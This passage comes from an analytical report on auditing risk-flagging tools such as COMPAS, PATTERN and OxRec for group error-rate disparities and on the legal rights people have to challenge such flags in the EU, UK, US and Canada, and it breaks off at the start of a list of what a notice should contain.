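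Kleinberg and colleagues do not say which condition to give up. The choice depends largely on what the flag is for. If it brings a penalty, a false positive harms an innocent person, so the false positive rate matters most. Chouldechova showed that if everyone flagged gets the same extra penalty, the average difference in punishment between two groups of non-reoffenders is that penalty times the difference in their false positive rates. In Broward County, those rates differed by 21 percentage points. If each flag had meant an extra year in custody, Black defendants who did not reoffend would have served about two and a half months more, on average, than white ones. If the flag brings help, such as drug treatment, being missed may be worse than being wrongly flagged, so the false negative rate matters more.

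### How much of a gap is unavoidable: PATTERN

These results prove that some gap must exist when base rates differ, but an agency could easily misuse them to excuse a gap of any size. PATTERN, the American federal prison tool, shows why an auditor should work out how much of the gap comes from the difference in base rates.

PATTERN sorts prisoners into four risk categories, and a flag here means a rating in the upper two, medium or high. Prisoners who take part in approved programmes can earn credit towards early release, and eligible prisoners in the two lower categories can earn five extra days of credit for every 30 days of participation. A wrong flag can therefore keep someone in prison longer. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested the tool on 40,293 people released between October 2018 and September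 2019. The figures below are for general reoffending, which means a return to federal custody or a new arrest within three years of release, not counting arrests for most traffic offences.

| Group | Base rate | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 43% | 19% | 37% | 72% |
| Black men | 50% | 41% | 23% | 66% |
| Hispanic men | 42% | 23% | 39% | 66% |
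| Native American men | 72% | 41% | 25% | 83% |
| Asian men | 28% | 12% | 37% | 67% |
| White women | 34% | 11% | 64% | 63% |
| Black women | 27% | 13% | 57% | 54% |
| Hispanic women | 28% | 9% | 69% | 57% |

The false positive rate for Black men is 22 percentage points higher than for white men, though their base rates differ by only seven points. If Black men had the same PPV and FNR as white men but kept their own base rate, the formula would give them a false positive rate of roughly 25 per cent. By this calculation, the difference in base rates explains about six of the 22 points. The rest arises because flags on Black men are less often correct and because the tool flags a larger share of the Black men who reoffend. PATTERN is also worse at ranking Black men by risk, with an AUC of 0.753, compared with 0.799 for white men.

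The figures for Black women are even harder to defend by pointing to base rates. Black women reoffended less often than white women, so the same calculation predicts a false positive rate of about 8 per cent for them, below the white women's 11 per cent. The actual rate was 13 per cent. The difference between 11 and 13 could be chance in a group of this size, but a more direct test also found a disparity. Black women were 7.9 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white women with the same score. For Black men the difference was 6.6 points. Both differences had grown since the previous year's study. Northpointe's reply that a score means the same thing for everyone would therefore not work for PATTERN.

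Native American men had the same high false positive rate as Black men, but at equal scores they were 12.5 percentage points more likely than white men to reoffend. More than half of those with a lower-risk rating reoffended. An auditor who published only one of these measures could therefore present the tool as either too harsh or too lenient towards them. The same is true for Black men in the version of PATTERN that predicts violence. It wrongly flags 47 per cent of Black men with no new arrest for violence, compared with 29 per cent of such white men, but underestimates Black men's risk by about five points relative to white men with the same score.

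Women overall had a lower false positive rate than men (11 per cent against 29) and a higher false negative rate (64 per cent against 30). PATTERN uses separate formulas and cut-offs for women and men, so part of the difference reflects where officials set those cut-offs.

Officials changed the cut-offs in 2022, which reduced the racial impact but did not remove the differences at equal scores. In September 2023 the Federal Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a way to count reconvictions instead of new arrests. According to the National Institute of Justice, this might shrink the differences, but nobody knew when the data would be ready.

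### Error rates and lists of names

The same study distinguishes differential impact from differential prediction, which arguments about profiling often confuse. Differential impact means that the tool flags a larger share of one group than another. PATTERN, for example, rated 59 per cent of Black men and 38 per cent of white men as medium or high risk for general reoffending. Differential prediction means that people with the same score reoffend at different rates depending on their group. An auditor can measure impact just by counting who was flagged in each group, but checking whether the flags were wrong also requires knowing who later reoffended, including among people who were not flagged.

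Outcome data for police lists are mostly missing. Much of the criticism of London's Gangs Matrix, a police database of suspected gang members, was about how many of the people on it were Black. The British section of Amnesty International called for a ban on predictive policing in *Automated Racism* (2025). In June 2026 Amnesty International widened that demand in *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders*, which asks all states to ban such systems in law enforcement, migration and social security, even where a human makes the final decision. It names racialised people, Muslims, migrants, disabled people and people on low incomes as the most likely to be labelled suspicious. It relies on legal argument and documented examples, and gives no false positive rates by group.

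Amnesty International would answer that no such rates can be trusted, because the data needed to predict crime or fraud properly do not exist and never will. This is a serious objection, particularly to police lists, because of the feedback problem described below. But it also weakens the claim that the tools are "consistently inaccurate", since nobody can measure inaccuracy without some record of who offended. Amnesty's stronger argument does not depend on error rates. If a list brings surveillance without any proven benefit, the burden it places on a group is a harm even when the predictions are no worse for that group than for others.

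Liberty's *Predictive policing*, a campaign page by the British civil liberties organisation, describes models in Bristol that have processed data on more than 90 per cent of the population. The inputs across these systems include mental health records, housing status and whether a child gets free school meals. Bristol City Council quietly dropped two models meant to identify children at risk of exploitation after staff called them "not fit for operational use". This is good evidence that the models were poor, but it doesn't show which children they misclassified. Liberty wants independent testing before the police can use any such system. A useful test would report error rates for each group, not just the ethnic make-up of the people on a force's list.

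### Looking for the cause: policing and the record

When a gap is larger than base rates explain, the auditor should look first at how the agency learned who had offended. For example, two districts might each have 10,000 residents, of whom 1,000 commit an offence every year. Police patrol the second district more heavily and arrest 400 offenders there, compared with 200 in the first. A model trained on those arrests will rate residents of the second district as twice as risky, although they offend at the same rate. If commanders then send patrols where the scores are high, officers will again record more offences in the second district, which will seem to confirm the model, and there will be no record of the uncaught offenders in the first district to correct it.

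In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac described this feedback loop in software that predicts where crime will happen. The same can happen with flags on people. For example, an arrest prompted by Chicago's heat list could raise the person's score. The underlying weakness is in criminal justice data, which the White House warned in 2016 are "notoriously poor", as quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024). Amnesty International points out that a similar problem arises with benefit fraud when an agency trains a model on claimants' honest mistakes as if they were fraud.

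The loop also distorts the audit, and not always in the expected direction. It can make a tool that treats two groups identically look biased against the group that is policed less. Suppose that each group has 1,000 people, of whom 400 offend, and that the tool flags 65 per cent of offenders and 20 per cent of everyone else. Police arrest half the offenders in one group and 80 per cent in the other. The auditor sees only arrests, and so counts offenders who were never caught as innocent. In the lightly policed group, 800 people have no arrest, and the tool flagged 250 of them, of whom 120 were innocent and 130 were uncaught offenders. The apparent false positive rate is therefore 31 per cent, compared with 25 per cent (172 out of 680) in the heavily policed group.

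Uneven policing can make a fair tool look biased, and it can also hide a real bias. If the tool is changed so that it unfairly flags 28 per cent of the innocent people in the heavily policed group, the apparent rate there rises to 32 per cent. That is almost the same as the other group's 31 per cent, so the tool passes the check.

Chouldechova raises the same difficulty about the COMPAS data. American police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015, so some people counted as non-reoffenders had probably reoffended. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, policing partly produces both the base rates of 51 and 39 per cent and the gap in wrong flags that those rates seem to make unavoidable. An auditor can roughly gauge this effect by repeating the comparison with different offences as the outcome. Victims report most robberies,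 for example, whereas police usually discover drug possession by searching people. If the gap differs a lot between the two offences, where officers search probably explains part of it.

### Neighbourhood, income and other proxies

Someone checking for unequal treatment can also look for proxies among the model's inputs. A proxy is a variable that carries information about another variable, as a postcode may about ethnicity. A model that leaves out race can still treat racial groups differently, because its other inputs may be distributed differently between them.

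OxRec, the Dutch probation tool, does not ask about ethnicity, but it does use a person's income and a score for their neighbourhood. The law professor Gijs van Dijck warned in 2020 that it could lead to ethnic profiling. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the probation service had decided there was no discrimination and so had taken no steps to measure, prevent or reduce it. The inspectors concluded that the two variables might disadvantage people with a migration background. They also cited the Dutch human rights institute's view that using such variables without additional safeguards is unlawful. They did not report that the tool had discriminated, and neither they nor the service could know without error rates for each group. The service paused OxRec for a separate reason, which was programming errors.

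The government defended the use of such variables in March 2026, when it answered questions from a member of parliament who suspected that officials would drop proven risk factors out of fear of alleged discrimination. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie* (2026), the state secretary for justice confirmed that neighbourhood, income and education are statistically related to reoffending and that ignoring them could make estimates less realistic. Age, sex and addiction also differ between groups, and using them can be justified if the agency gives reasons. The probation service will remove a variable only if it turns out to make an unjustified distinction.

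This position is reasonable but incomplete. A tool that underestimates risk can expose victims to harm, and removing an input does not always help the group it was meant to help, since the model may put more weight on something related, such as unemployment. But a correlation with reoffending is weak evidence for keeping a variable. A better test is how much accuracy the variable adds to a model that already includes the person's age, past violence and drug use, and very little published research measures this for neighbourhood data. When asked whether removing variables would affect accuracy, the state secretary gave no figure and referred to the probation service's ongoing review.

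The service could use records it already holds to test whether the neighbourhood score is worth keeping. Its analysts would fit the model with and without the score, set the cut-offs so that both versions flag the same number of people, and compare the error rates for each group. If the version without the score makes hardly any more mistakes overall and wrongly flags fewer people with a migration background, there is little reason to keep the score. If accuracy falls sharply, the government has a real argument for keeping it, but the analysts would also need to check the effect of policing. A neighbourhood may predict arrests partly because police patrol it heavily, in which case some of the lost accuracy reflected where officers patrol rather than who offends.

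Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), the full report behind the call for a ban, rejects such technical measures as ineffective and describes discrimination as a core feature of risk profiling. The comparison is still worth making because it takes little work, and a large gap that remained after every attempt to reduce it would be stronger evidence for a ban than the general argument.

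### What an appeal body needs to see

A Black prisoner whom PATTERN wrongly rates as high risk can see his own rating and perhaps the facts behind it, but his file does not show that the tool wrongly flags Black men at more than twice the rate of white men. Homeowners who sued the insurer State Farm over its treatment of Black customers' claims relied on a survey of policyholders to show a pattern, but such a survey is far beyond the means of most people with a single complaint.

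The body that hears appeals cannot calculate a false positive rate from its own caseload, which includes only people who were flagged and chose to appeal. It also needs data on people who were flagged and did not appeal, and on those the tool never flagged. The agency should therefore give it four counts for each group: people flagged who offended, people flagged who did not, people not flagged who offended, and people not flagged who did not. All the rates in this section can be calculated from these counts. The body also needs the observed reoffending rate at each score for each group, because the four counts would not have revealed that the same PATTERN score corresponds to different reoffending rates in different groups. To produce these figures, some agencies will have to start recording ethnicity, which is sensitive information, and limit who can see it.

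The chance that a Black man's flag is wrong is one minus the PPV, or 34 per cent, averaged over all flagged people in the group. Reviewers could easily mistake the 41 per cent false positive rate in the table for that figure. They also should not subtract 6.6 points from a Black man's estimated risk, because that would again judge him by his resemblance to other people and might itself count as unlawful discrimination.

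The figures can still affect an individual case. A reviewer who knows that scores overstate the risk for people like the appellant has good reason to rely less on the score and more on evidence about that person's conduct. If the gap seems to come from one input, such as neighbourhood, the reviewer can ask what the result would have been without it. Since the same fault will affect people who never appeal, the appeal body needs the power to send the tool back to the agency for correction, whatever it decides about the appellant.

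## Finding the legal right to challenge a flag

A person who wants to challenge a risk flag has to find a right in data protection law, AI regulation or constitutional law, because none of the legal systems below has a single law on risk flags. Most of those rights depend on who issued the flag, whether a human took part in the decision, and how serious the effects were. An adviser should establish these facts before consulting the statutes, because the same kind of flag may carry a stronger right of challenge when an insurer issues it than when the police do.

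### Who issued the flag

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies and most public bodies. The Law Enforcement Directive covers authorities that handle personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime or to carry out sentences, so it applies to flags from police and probation services. An insurer that suspects a customer of fraud falls under the GDPR, even though fraud is a crime, because it normally has no public powers. Benefit agencies usually fall under the GDPR too, unless national law gives them the power to investigate crimes.

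| Who issued the flag | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer or other company | GDPR, Article 22 | UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | State insurance law, and sometimes consumer-report law |
| Benefit agency | GDPR, Article 22, and the national law that authorises the decision | UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Constitutional due process and the benefit statute |
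| Police or probation service | National law implementing Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive | Data Protection Act 2018, sections 50A to 50D | Constitutional due process, if the flag costs the person liberty or property |

The EU's AI Act applies on top of the European column.

### Whether the decision was solely automated

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing". Under joint guidelines from European data protection authorities, an agency cannot escape the article by having a clerk sign each result, although the literal wording would allow it. The human must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

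The Court of Justice of the European Union widened the article's scope further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the outline of its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

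The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. On SCHUFA's reading, the applicant could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how the score worked, and not from the agency, which did.

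A company that sells fraud scores to insurers is in much the same position as SCHUFA. The argument is harder for police flags, because the SCHUFA case was about contracts and the Court did not rule on policing. The Law Enforcement Directive also uses the word "solely", so a lawyer can still argue that the Court should read it the same way.

### Whether the effects were serious enough

Article 22 also requires a decision that has a legal effect on the person or "similarly significantly affects" them. Refusing a benefit or cancelling a contract has a legal effect. Under the authorities' guidelines, the second condition depends on whether the decision substantially changes someone's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes the person from something. Refusing an insurance claim because of a fraud score probably meets this condition, but having an employee look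 at the file for a day probably does not.

Police lists are hard to challenge because being on one does not change a person's legal rights. Robert McDaniel's rights were the same after Barbara West warned him in 2013 as they had been before. To challenge the flag, his lawyer would have needed to point to later treatment, such as police visits or selection for tougher prosecution, and show that the flag had caused it.

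American law has a similar hurdle. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police chiefs in Kentucky had sent shops a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included a man whose shoplifting charge had not led to a conviction. The Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation alone did not deprive him of liberty or property, so the Constitution gave him no right to a hearing. A person on a police list has to show some further loss, which is easier if the list keeps them off flights than if it only leads officers to watch them.

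### What the GDPR gives the person flagged

The Court of Justice reads Article 22 as a ban on solely automated decisions with serious effects, with three exceptions. A company may automate a decision that is necessary for a contract, or one to which the person has explicitly consented. National or EU law may also authorise an automated decision. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision.

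For decisions that a law authorises, Article 22 requires that law to contain suitable safeguards but does not list them. The right to challenge such decisions appears only in the regulation's preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duty by itself. In benefit fraud cases, agencies usually rely on a national statute, so the claimant's adviser has to look for the right there and, if it is missing, argue that the statute does not meet Article 22.

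Article 15 of the GDPR also entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained that phrase in February 2025 in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment of her.

The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company might meet the requirement by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. A person seeking recourse would also want to know this, but the Court's purpose was to let people check their data and contest the decision.

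The ruling might require an insurer to explain in a letter that the score rose mainly because of two earlier claims and would have been below the threshold without them. A claimant who had made only one earlier claim would then know to dispute that number.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right of access and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret. An appellant who is refused an explanation on this ground should therefore ask whether the company has given the information to the authority or a court.

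### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would rewrite part of Article 22. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticizes the proposal in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), saying the Commission wants to move away from the general ban on automated decisions and make them easier.

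The member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, at first seemed to reject the idea. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed a Council draft that appeared to have removed the changes to the article's structure. Part of the proposal then reappeared in the preamble of a revised draft dated 21 May, Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Although the preamble again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, it also says that a company relying on the contract exception may automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

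That clarification would mostly help businesses such as insurers. At present, a customer can argue that automation was not "necessary" for the contract because an employee could have assessed the claim. The May wording would largely defeat that argument. It does not mention the separate right to contest the result. It would also have little effect on people flagged by the police, whose data the GDPR does not cover.

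The May text is only a draft and does not represent the member states' final view. They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, in document 14756/26. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, explains that negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has adopted its own position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Parliament is expected to do so in February, and that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The existing Article 22, as interpreted in SCHUFA, applies until the two institutions agree on a text and it takes effect.

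### Police and probation flags in the European Union

Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive is the weaker counterpart of Article 22 of the GDPR. It requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decisions. That law must provide safeguards, but the article names only a right to human intervention. The rights to an explanation and to challenge the decision appear only in the preamble.

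The directive's right of access is narrower too. It entitles people to the data that police hold about them, but not to information about the "logic involved", as the GDPR does, and member states may restrict access to protect an investigation. Someone flagged by the police may therefore learn that their file lists an arrest but not how much the arrest counted towards the flag. However, Article 11 bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnicity, health or religion, and national law cannot authorise an exception.

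*Ligue des droits humains*, the 2022 judgment on airline passenger data, gives flagged people more protection than Article 11 does. The Court upheld the screening scheme on several conditions. Member states must give the officers who review automated matches clear rules and objective criteria, and the officers must keep records so that others can check whether their reviews were lawful. If an officer's conclusion differs from the automated result, the officer's conclusion prevails. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention, partly because their opacity could deprive people of an effective remedy.

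Under the judgment, the person must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and the software work to decide whether to sue, though the authority need not reveal the criteria at that stage. Once the case is in court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program operated. The person must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at stake.

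Strictly speaking, these conditions bind only the passenger scheme, but people on other police lists can still use them. The Court based the right of challenge on Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees an effective remedy, and the Charter also binds national authorities when they apply the Law Enforcement Directive. A police force that refuses to show a judge how its list works would have to justify giving the people on it a weaker remedy than passengers have.

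### What the AI Act bans

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a criminal offence "based solely on" profiling or on an assessment of their personality traits. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their behaviour. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act in July 2026 but kept the ban, as shown by the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

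The word "solely" limits this ban as it limits Article 22, but here it refers to the basis for the prediction, not to who makes the decision. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis of the European Commission's guidelines on the ban, explains that a system may fall outside the ban if its assessment also considers other elements. To prevent evasion, the guidelines require those elements to be real, substantial and meaningful, so a police force could not claim an exemption by adding one token fact to a personality profile.

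There is also an express exception for software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The guidelines give the example of software that detects suspicious behaviour in a crowd, followed by a meaningful human assessment. Other uses fall outside the ban altogether:

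- Predictions about places, if they do not profile individuals.
- Predictions of administrative offences, which are less serious than crimes.
- Systems used exclusively for national security.

The ban mostly doesn't cover private companies either, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it can cover a company to which the law gives public powers, or one that predicts crime on behalf of the police. It may also cover a bank that has to profile its customers under money-laundering law. It probably doesn't cover an insurer that checks claims purely for its own business, and the insurer's flags usually concern a past claim rather than a future offence.

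A list like Chicago's would be a difficult case. A score based on who a man's friends are, with no specific crime under investigation, comes close to what the ban describes. But the list also used arrests, which the police could argue were objective facts. Someone challenging the list could reply that an arrest for marijuana possession has no direct link to a future shooting. Reoffending tools such as OxRec are less likely to be banned because they score convicted people and use past offences among other facts. The Act classifies tools that assess the risk of offending, but not solely by profiling, as "high-risk", meaning they are legal but subject to extra duties.

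The ban does not create an appeal procedure, but a flagged person can complain to the national authority that enforces the Act, or argue in court that the flag is unlawful because the system that produced it is unlawful. Either step could end the use of the whole system, a far better result than removing one name, but the person would need to know a good deal about how the system works.

### The right to an explanation under the AI Act

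Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers more cases than Article 22 because it does not require a solely automated decision. A prisoner whose probation officer relied partly on a risk score could use it. But it does not oblige anyone to reconsider the decision, so the person has to take the explanation to a court or complaints body that can change the result. It also does not apply where EU or national law restricts the duty to explain, and police forces are likely to rely on such restrictions.

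The high-risk list covers police and probation tools that assess people's risk of offending, and tools that assess their risk of becoming a victim, so it would include both meanings of Chicago's "party to violence". It also covers systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits. In insurance, it covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so a fraud score on a car insurance claim is not on the list.

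The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for systems on this list from August 2026 to December 2027. A lawyer could argue that Article 86 already applies, because it is in a different chapter from most of those duties. But the article depends on the Act's classification of systems as high-risk, so it is safer to assume that nobody can rely on it before December 2027.

Public authorities may have even longer to comply for systems they already use. The original Act gave them until 2 August 2030, and Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package* lists the same date in the Commission's proposal to amend it. So someone flagged in 2028 by an old police system may have no right to an explanation under the Act, unless the developers have significantly changed the system's design since it came into use.

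An authority may also deny that its tool is AI. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. OxRec is a fixed formula, and an agency could argue that applying it involves no inference. A challenger could reply that researchers derived its weights from data, as they do for many simple machine-learning models. This dispute doesn't arise under Article 22 or the Law Enforcement Directive, which apply to any automated processing.

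Article 4a, one of the 2026 amendments, could help people who argue that a tool discriminates. It lets organisations that use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This makes it harder for an agency to claim that data protection law prevents it from measuring error rates by ethnic group. However, the article only permits these organisations to process the data, so an appellant cannot use it to force an agency to do the analysis.

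### The United Kingdom

British law followed the European model until 5 February 2026, when the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force. For companies and ordinary public bodies, these rules are in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the British version of the European regulation.

The new rules largely lift the earlier ban, which had exceptions, on making significant decisions by software alone. An organisation may now make such decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. The 2025 Act also created a simplified legal basis for using personal data to detect or prevent crime, including fraud, but an organisation that relies on it may not make a significant decision by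 software alone.

The change has both advantages and disadvantages for a flagged person. An insurer no longer has to show that automation was necessary, but the right to contest now applies to automated decisions generally. This includes decisions that a statute authorises, where the European text leaves the safeguards to that statute.

The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", which is clearer than the European wording. Organisations must consider how far profiling produced the decision when they judge whether a human was meaningfully involved. British courts may take account of SCHUFA but do not have to follow it, because the EU court decided it after the UK left.

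Police and probation services have parallel rules in sections 50A to 50D of the Data Protection Act 2018. These give people the same four safeguards, which on paper is more than are listed in Article 11 of the European directive. But the police may withhold them when necessary to protect, for example, an investigation or public security. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person may never learn that this happened, in which case they cannot supply facts that would have changed the reviewer's mind.

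### The United States: due process

An American who challenges a government flag usually starts from the Constitution. The person must first show a loss of liberty or property. Courts then decide what procedure the government owed by using the balancing test that Citron wanted them to widen. Under this test, from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of wrongly losing it, and the probable value of extra safeguards against the government's interest, including cost.

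George Eldridge lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. The US Supreme Court ruled against him, partly because he could have a full hearing afterwards and recover the money if he won. It also reasoned that such decisions usually relied on medical reports, so hearing him in person would add little. A government lawyer could make the same argument about a risk flag, which also relies on records.

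The right to challenge a flag turns on the risk of a wrongful loss, which depends largely on error rates. Most fraud flags from Michigan's MiDAS system were false, so that risk was very high, and even a letter asking the claimant to explain a discrepancy would have caught many mistakes at little cost. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court let claimants pursue a due process case against officials who had worked on the system. An appellant's lawyer should therefore ask early for the system's positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are correct, because it can support a legal argument.

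The test helps less when a wrong flag does only moderate harm to each person, because a judge may find the cost of a hearing too high even if the flag is usually wrong. The test is also flexible by design, so a person cannot know beforehand whether they will get a full hearing, a chance to write a letter, or nothing.

### The United States: risk scores at sentencing

*State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016, is the leading American case on risk scores in sentencing. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores, which were high on all three risk scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

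Loomis argued that he could not check whether the scores were accurate because the company treated its method as a trade secret. He also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence, and that the tool should not have used his sex. The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could check the answers and public records that went into it, that the judge had other reasons for the sentence, and that using sex made the predictions more accurate.

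The first part of this reasoning is the weakest, because checking inputs can reveal a wrongly recorded arrest but not a wrong weight. The faults in the Dutch OxRec software could have put a prisoner in the wrong risk category even if all the prisoner's answers were correct.

The court did set limits. A judge may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether a person can safely live in the community. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any pre-sentence report that contains a score has to warn the judge of the following:

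- The company's trade secrecy prevents disclosure of how COMPAS weighs the factors.
- The scores rest on group data and cannot identify a particular person as high-risk.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
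- The tool's original purpose was to help prison authorities with treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges with sentencing.

A defence lawyer can quote these warnings, but they mention that "some studies" have raised questions without giving error rates, so a judge cannot learn from them how often a high score is wrong. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin courts, though lawyers elsewhere often cite it.

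### Federal guidance and Colorado's law

In April 2025, the White House budget office set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21. AI counts as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and many law enforcement uses are presumed to qualify. Agencies had a year to meet minimum practices for high-impact AI, which include giving people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, without placing an unnecessary burden on them.

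A memorandum is an instruction from the government to its own agencies, so it does not bind state courts, city police or insurers. Agencies can also waive some of its requirements. A person flagged by a federal agency can still cite the memorandum, because an agency that ignores it will have trouble explaining why an appeal was impractical.

In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed an AI Act that would give people an explanation of harmful decisions, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The Act covers decisions about matters such as insurance and essential government services when AI is a "substantial factor" in them, but it doesn't cover policing or sentencing. Legislators first postponed its start from February to June 2026, then moved to replace it with a narrower law beginning in January 2027. An adviser in Colorado would therefore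 need to check which version covers the date of the decision.

### Canada: a duty to check the tool

In *Ewert v. Canada*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2018, Jeffrey Ewert challenged five psychological and risk assessment tools that the prison service used in decisions such as security classification. Ewert, a Métis man who had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons, argued that nobody had shown the tools to be reliable for Indigenous prisoners.

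He relied mainly on a statute that requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The government argued that "information" meant facts in the file, such as names and convictions, but the majority held that it also covered the tools' results. The service had broken the statute because it had known for years of concerns that the tools might be culturally biased, yet kept using them without doing the research needed to find out.

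Ewert only had to show that the prison service had good reason to doubt the tools and had not checked them, not that his own scores were wrong or that the tools were biased. This is much easier for a prisoner, who rarely has the data to calculate an error rate.

The Court declared only that the service had breached its duty. It did not change Ewert's scores or order his release. It also rejected his constitutional claims, finding too little evidence that the tools had treated him unequally. A declaration can force an agency to test its tools, but the person who won it may still need a separate appeal against their own classification.

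Lawyers elsewhere could try a similar argument. The GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive both require organisations to keep personal data accurate, and a risk category attached to a named person is personal data. It is less clear whether a probabilistic prediction can be "inaccurate". The argument works best where the agency has no validation study for people like the appellant, or has found faults in the software and done nothing about them.

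### Flags that only support an officer

The largest gap in these rights concerns flags that a human considers before acting. Article 22, Article 11 of the directive and the British rules all exclude decisions with real human involvement, and the AI Act's ban exempts software that supports a human assessment. Almost every police or probation flag is acted on by someone who could, in theory, have ignored it. In Chicago, a commander decided to visit McDaniel, and Dutch probation officers combined OxRec with their own judgement.

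The reason for the exclusion is that an officer who weighs the evidence properly gives the person some of the protection these laws are meant to secure, and a right to contest every piece of software that influenced an official would cover a great deal of routine work. But the laws assume that the officer affects the outcome, and agencies rarely record whether that is true. The Dutch government said nobody could reconstruct how OxRec had influenced its officers' advice.

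SCHUFA offers the best way around the problem in Europe, because an appellant can argue that the officer drew strongly on the score. If a probation service flags 1,000 people as high-risk and its officers depart from the flag in 20 cases, the 98 per cent agreement rate would support that argument but not prove it. An appellant should therefore ask how many flags reviewers rejected, and request any notes the officer made on the appellant's case.

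Lawmakers could close much of the gap by changing the threshold. The test in the American memorandum is whether the output was a principal basis for the decision, and the test in Colorado's 2024 law is whether it was a substantial factor. Either test would cover a decision by a probation officer who relied heavily on a score but added a paragraph of their own. Agencies would then have to record how much weight the officer gave the flag, since otherwise neither side could prove whether the right applied.

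Until then, a person whose flag only helped an officer decide has to rely on rights that apply whether or not a decision was automated. They can ask to see the data and have it corrected, bring a discrimination claim, or challenge the officer's decision under the rules that apply to any official. In such a challenge, the flag is just one piece of evidence, and the person may not know it exists.

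## Telling people they have been flagged, and when secrecy is justified

A person who has been flagged may have a right to see the data, correct it and put their case to a reviewer, but they have no reason to use any of these rights until somebody tells them about the flag.

Secrecy also makes a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 people, tells 50 of them, and receives five appeals. The agency could report that only 0.5 per cent of its flags led to an appeal, even though 10 per cent of the people it told appealed.

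### What a notice should contain

A notice is usable if the person can decide from it whether to object, and can then do so without hiring an investigator. It needs six things:

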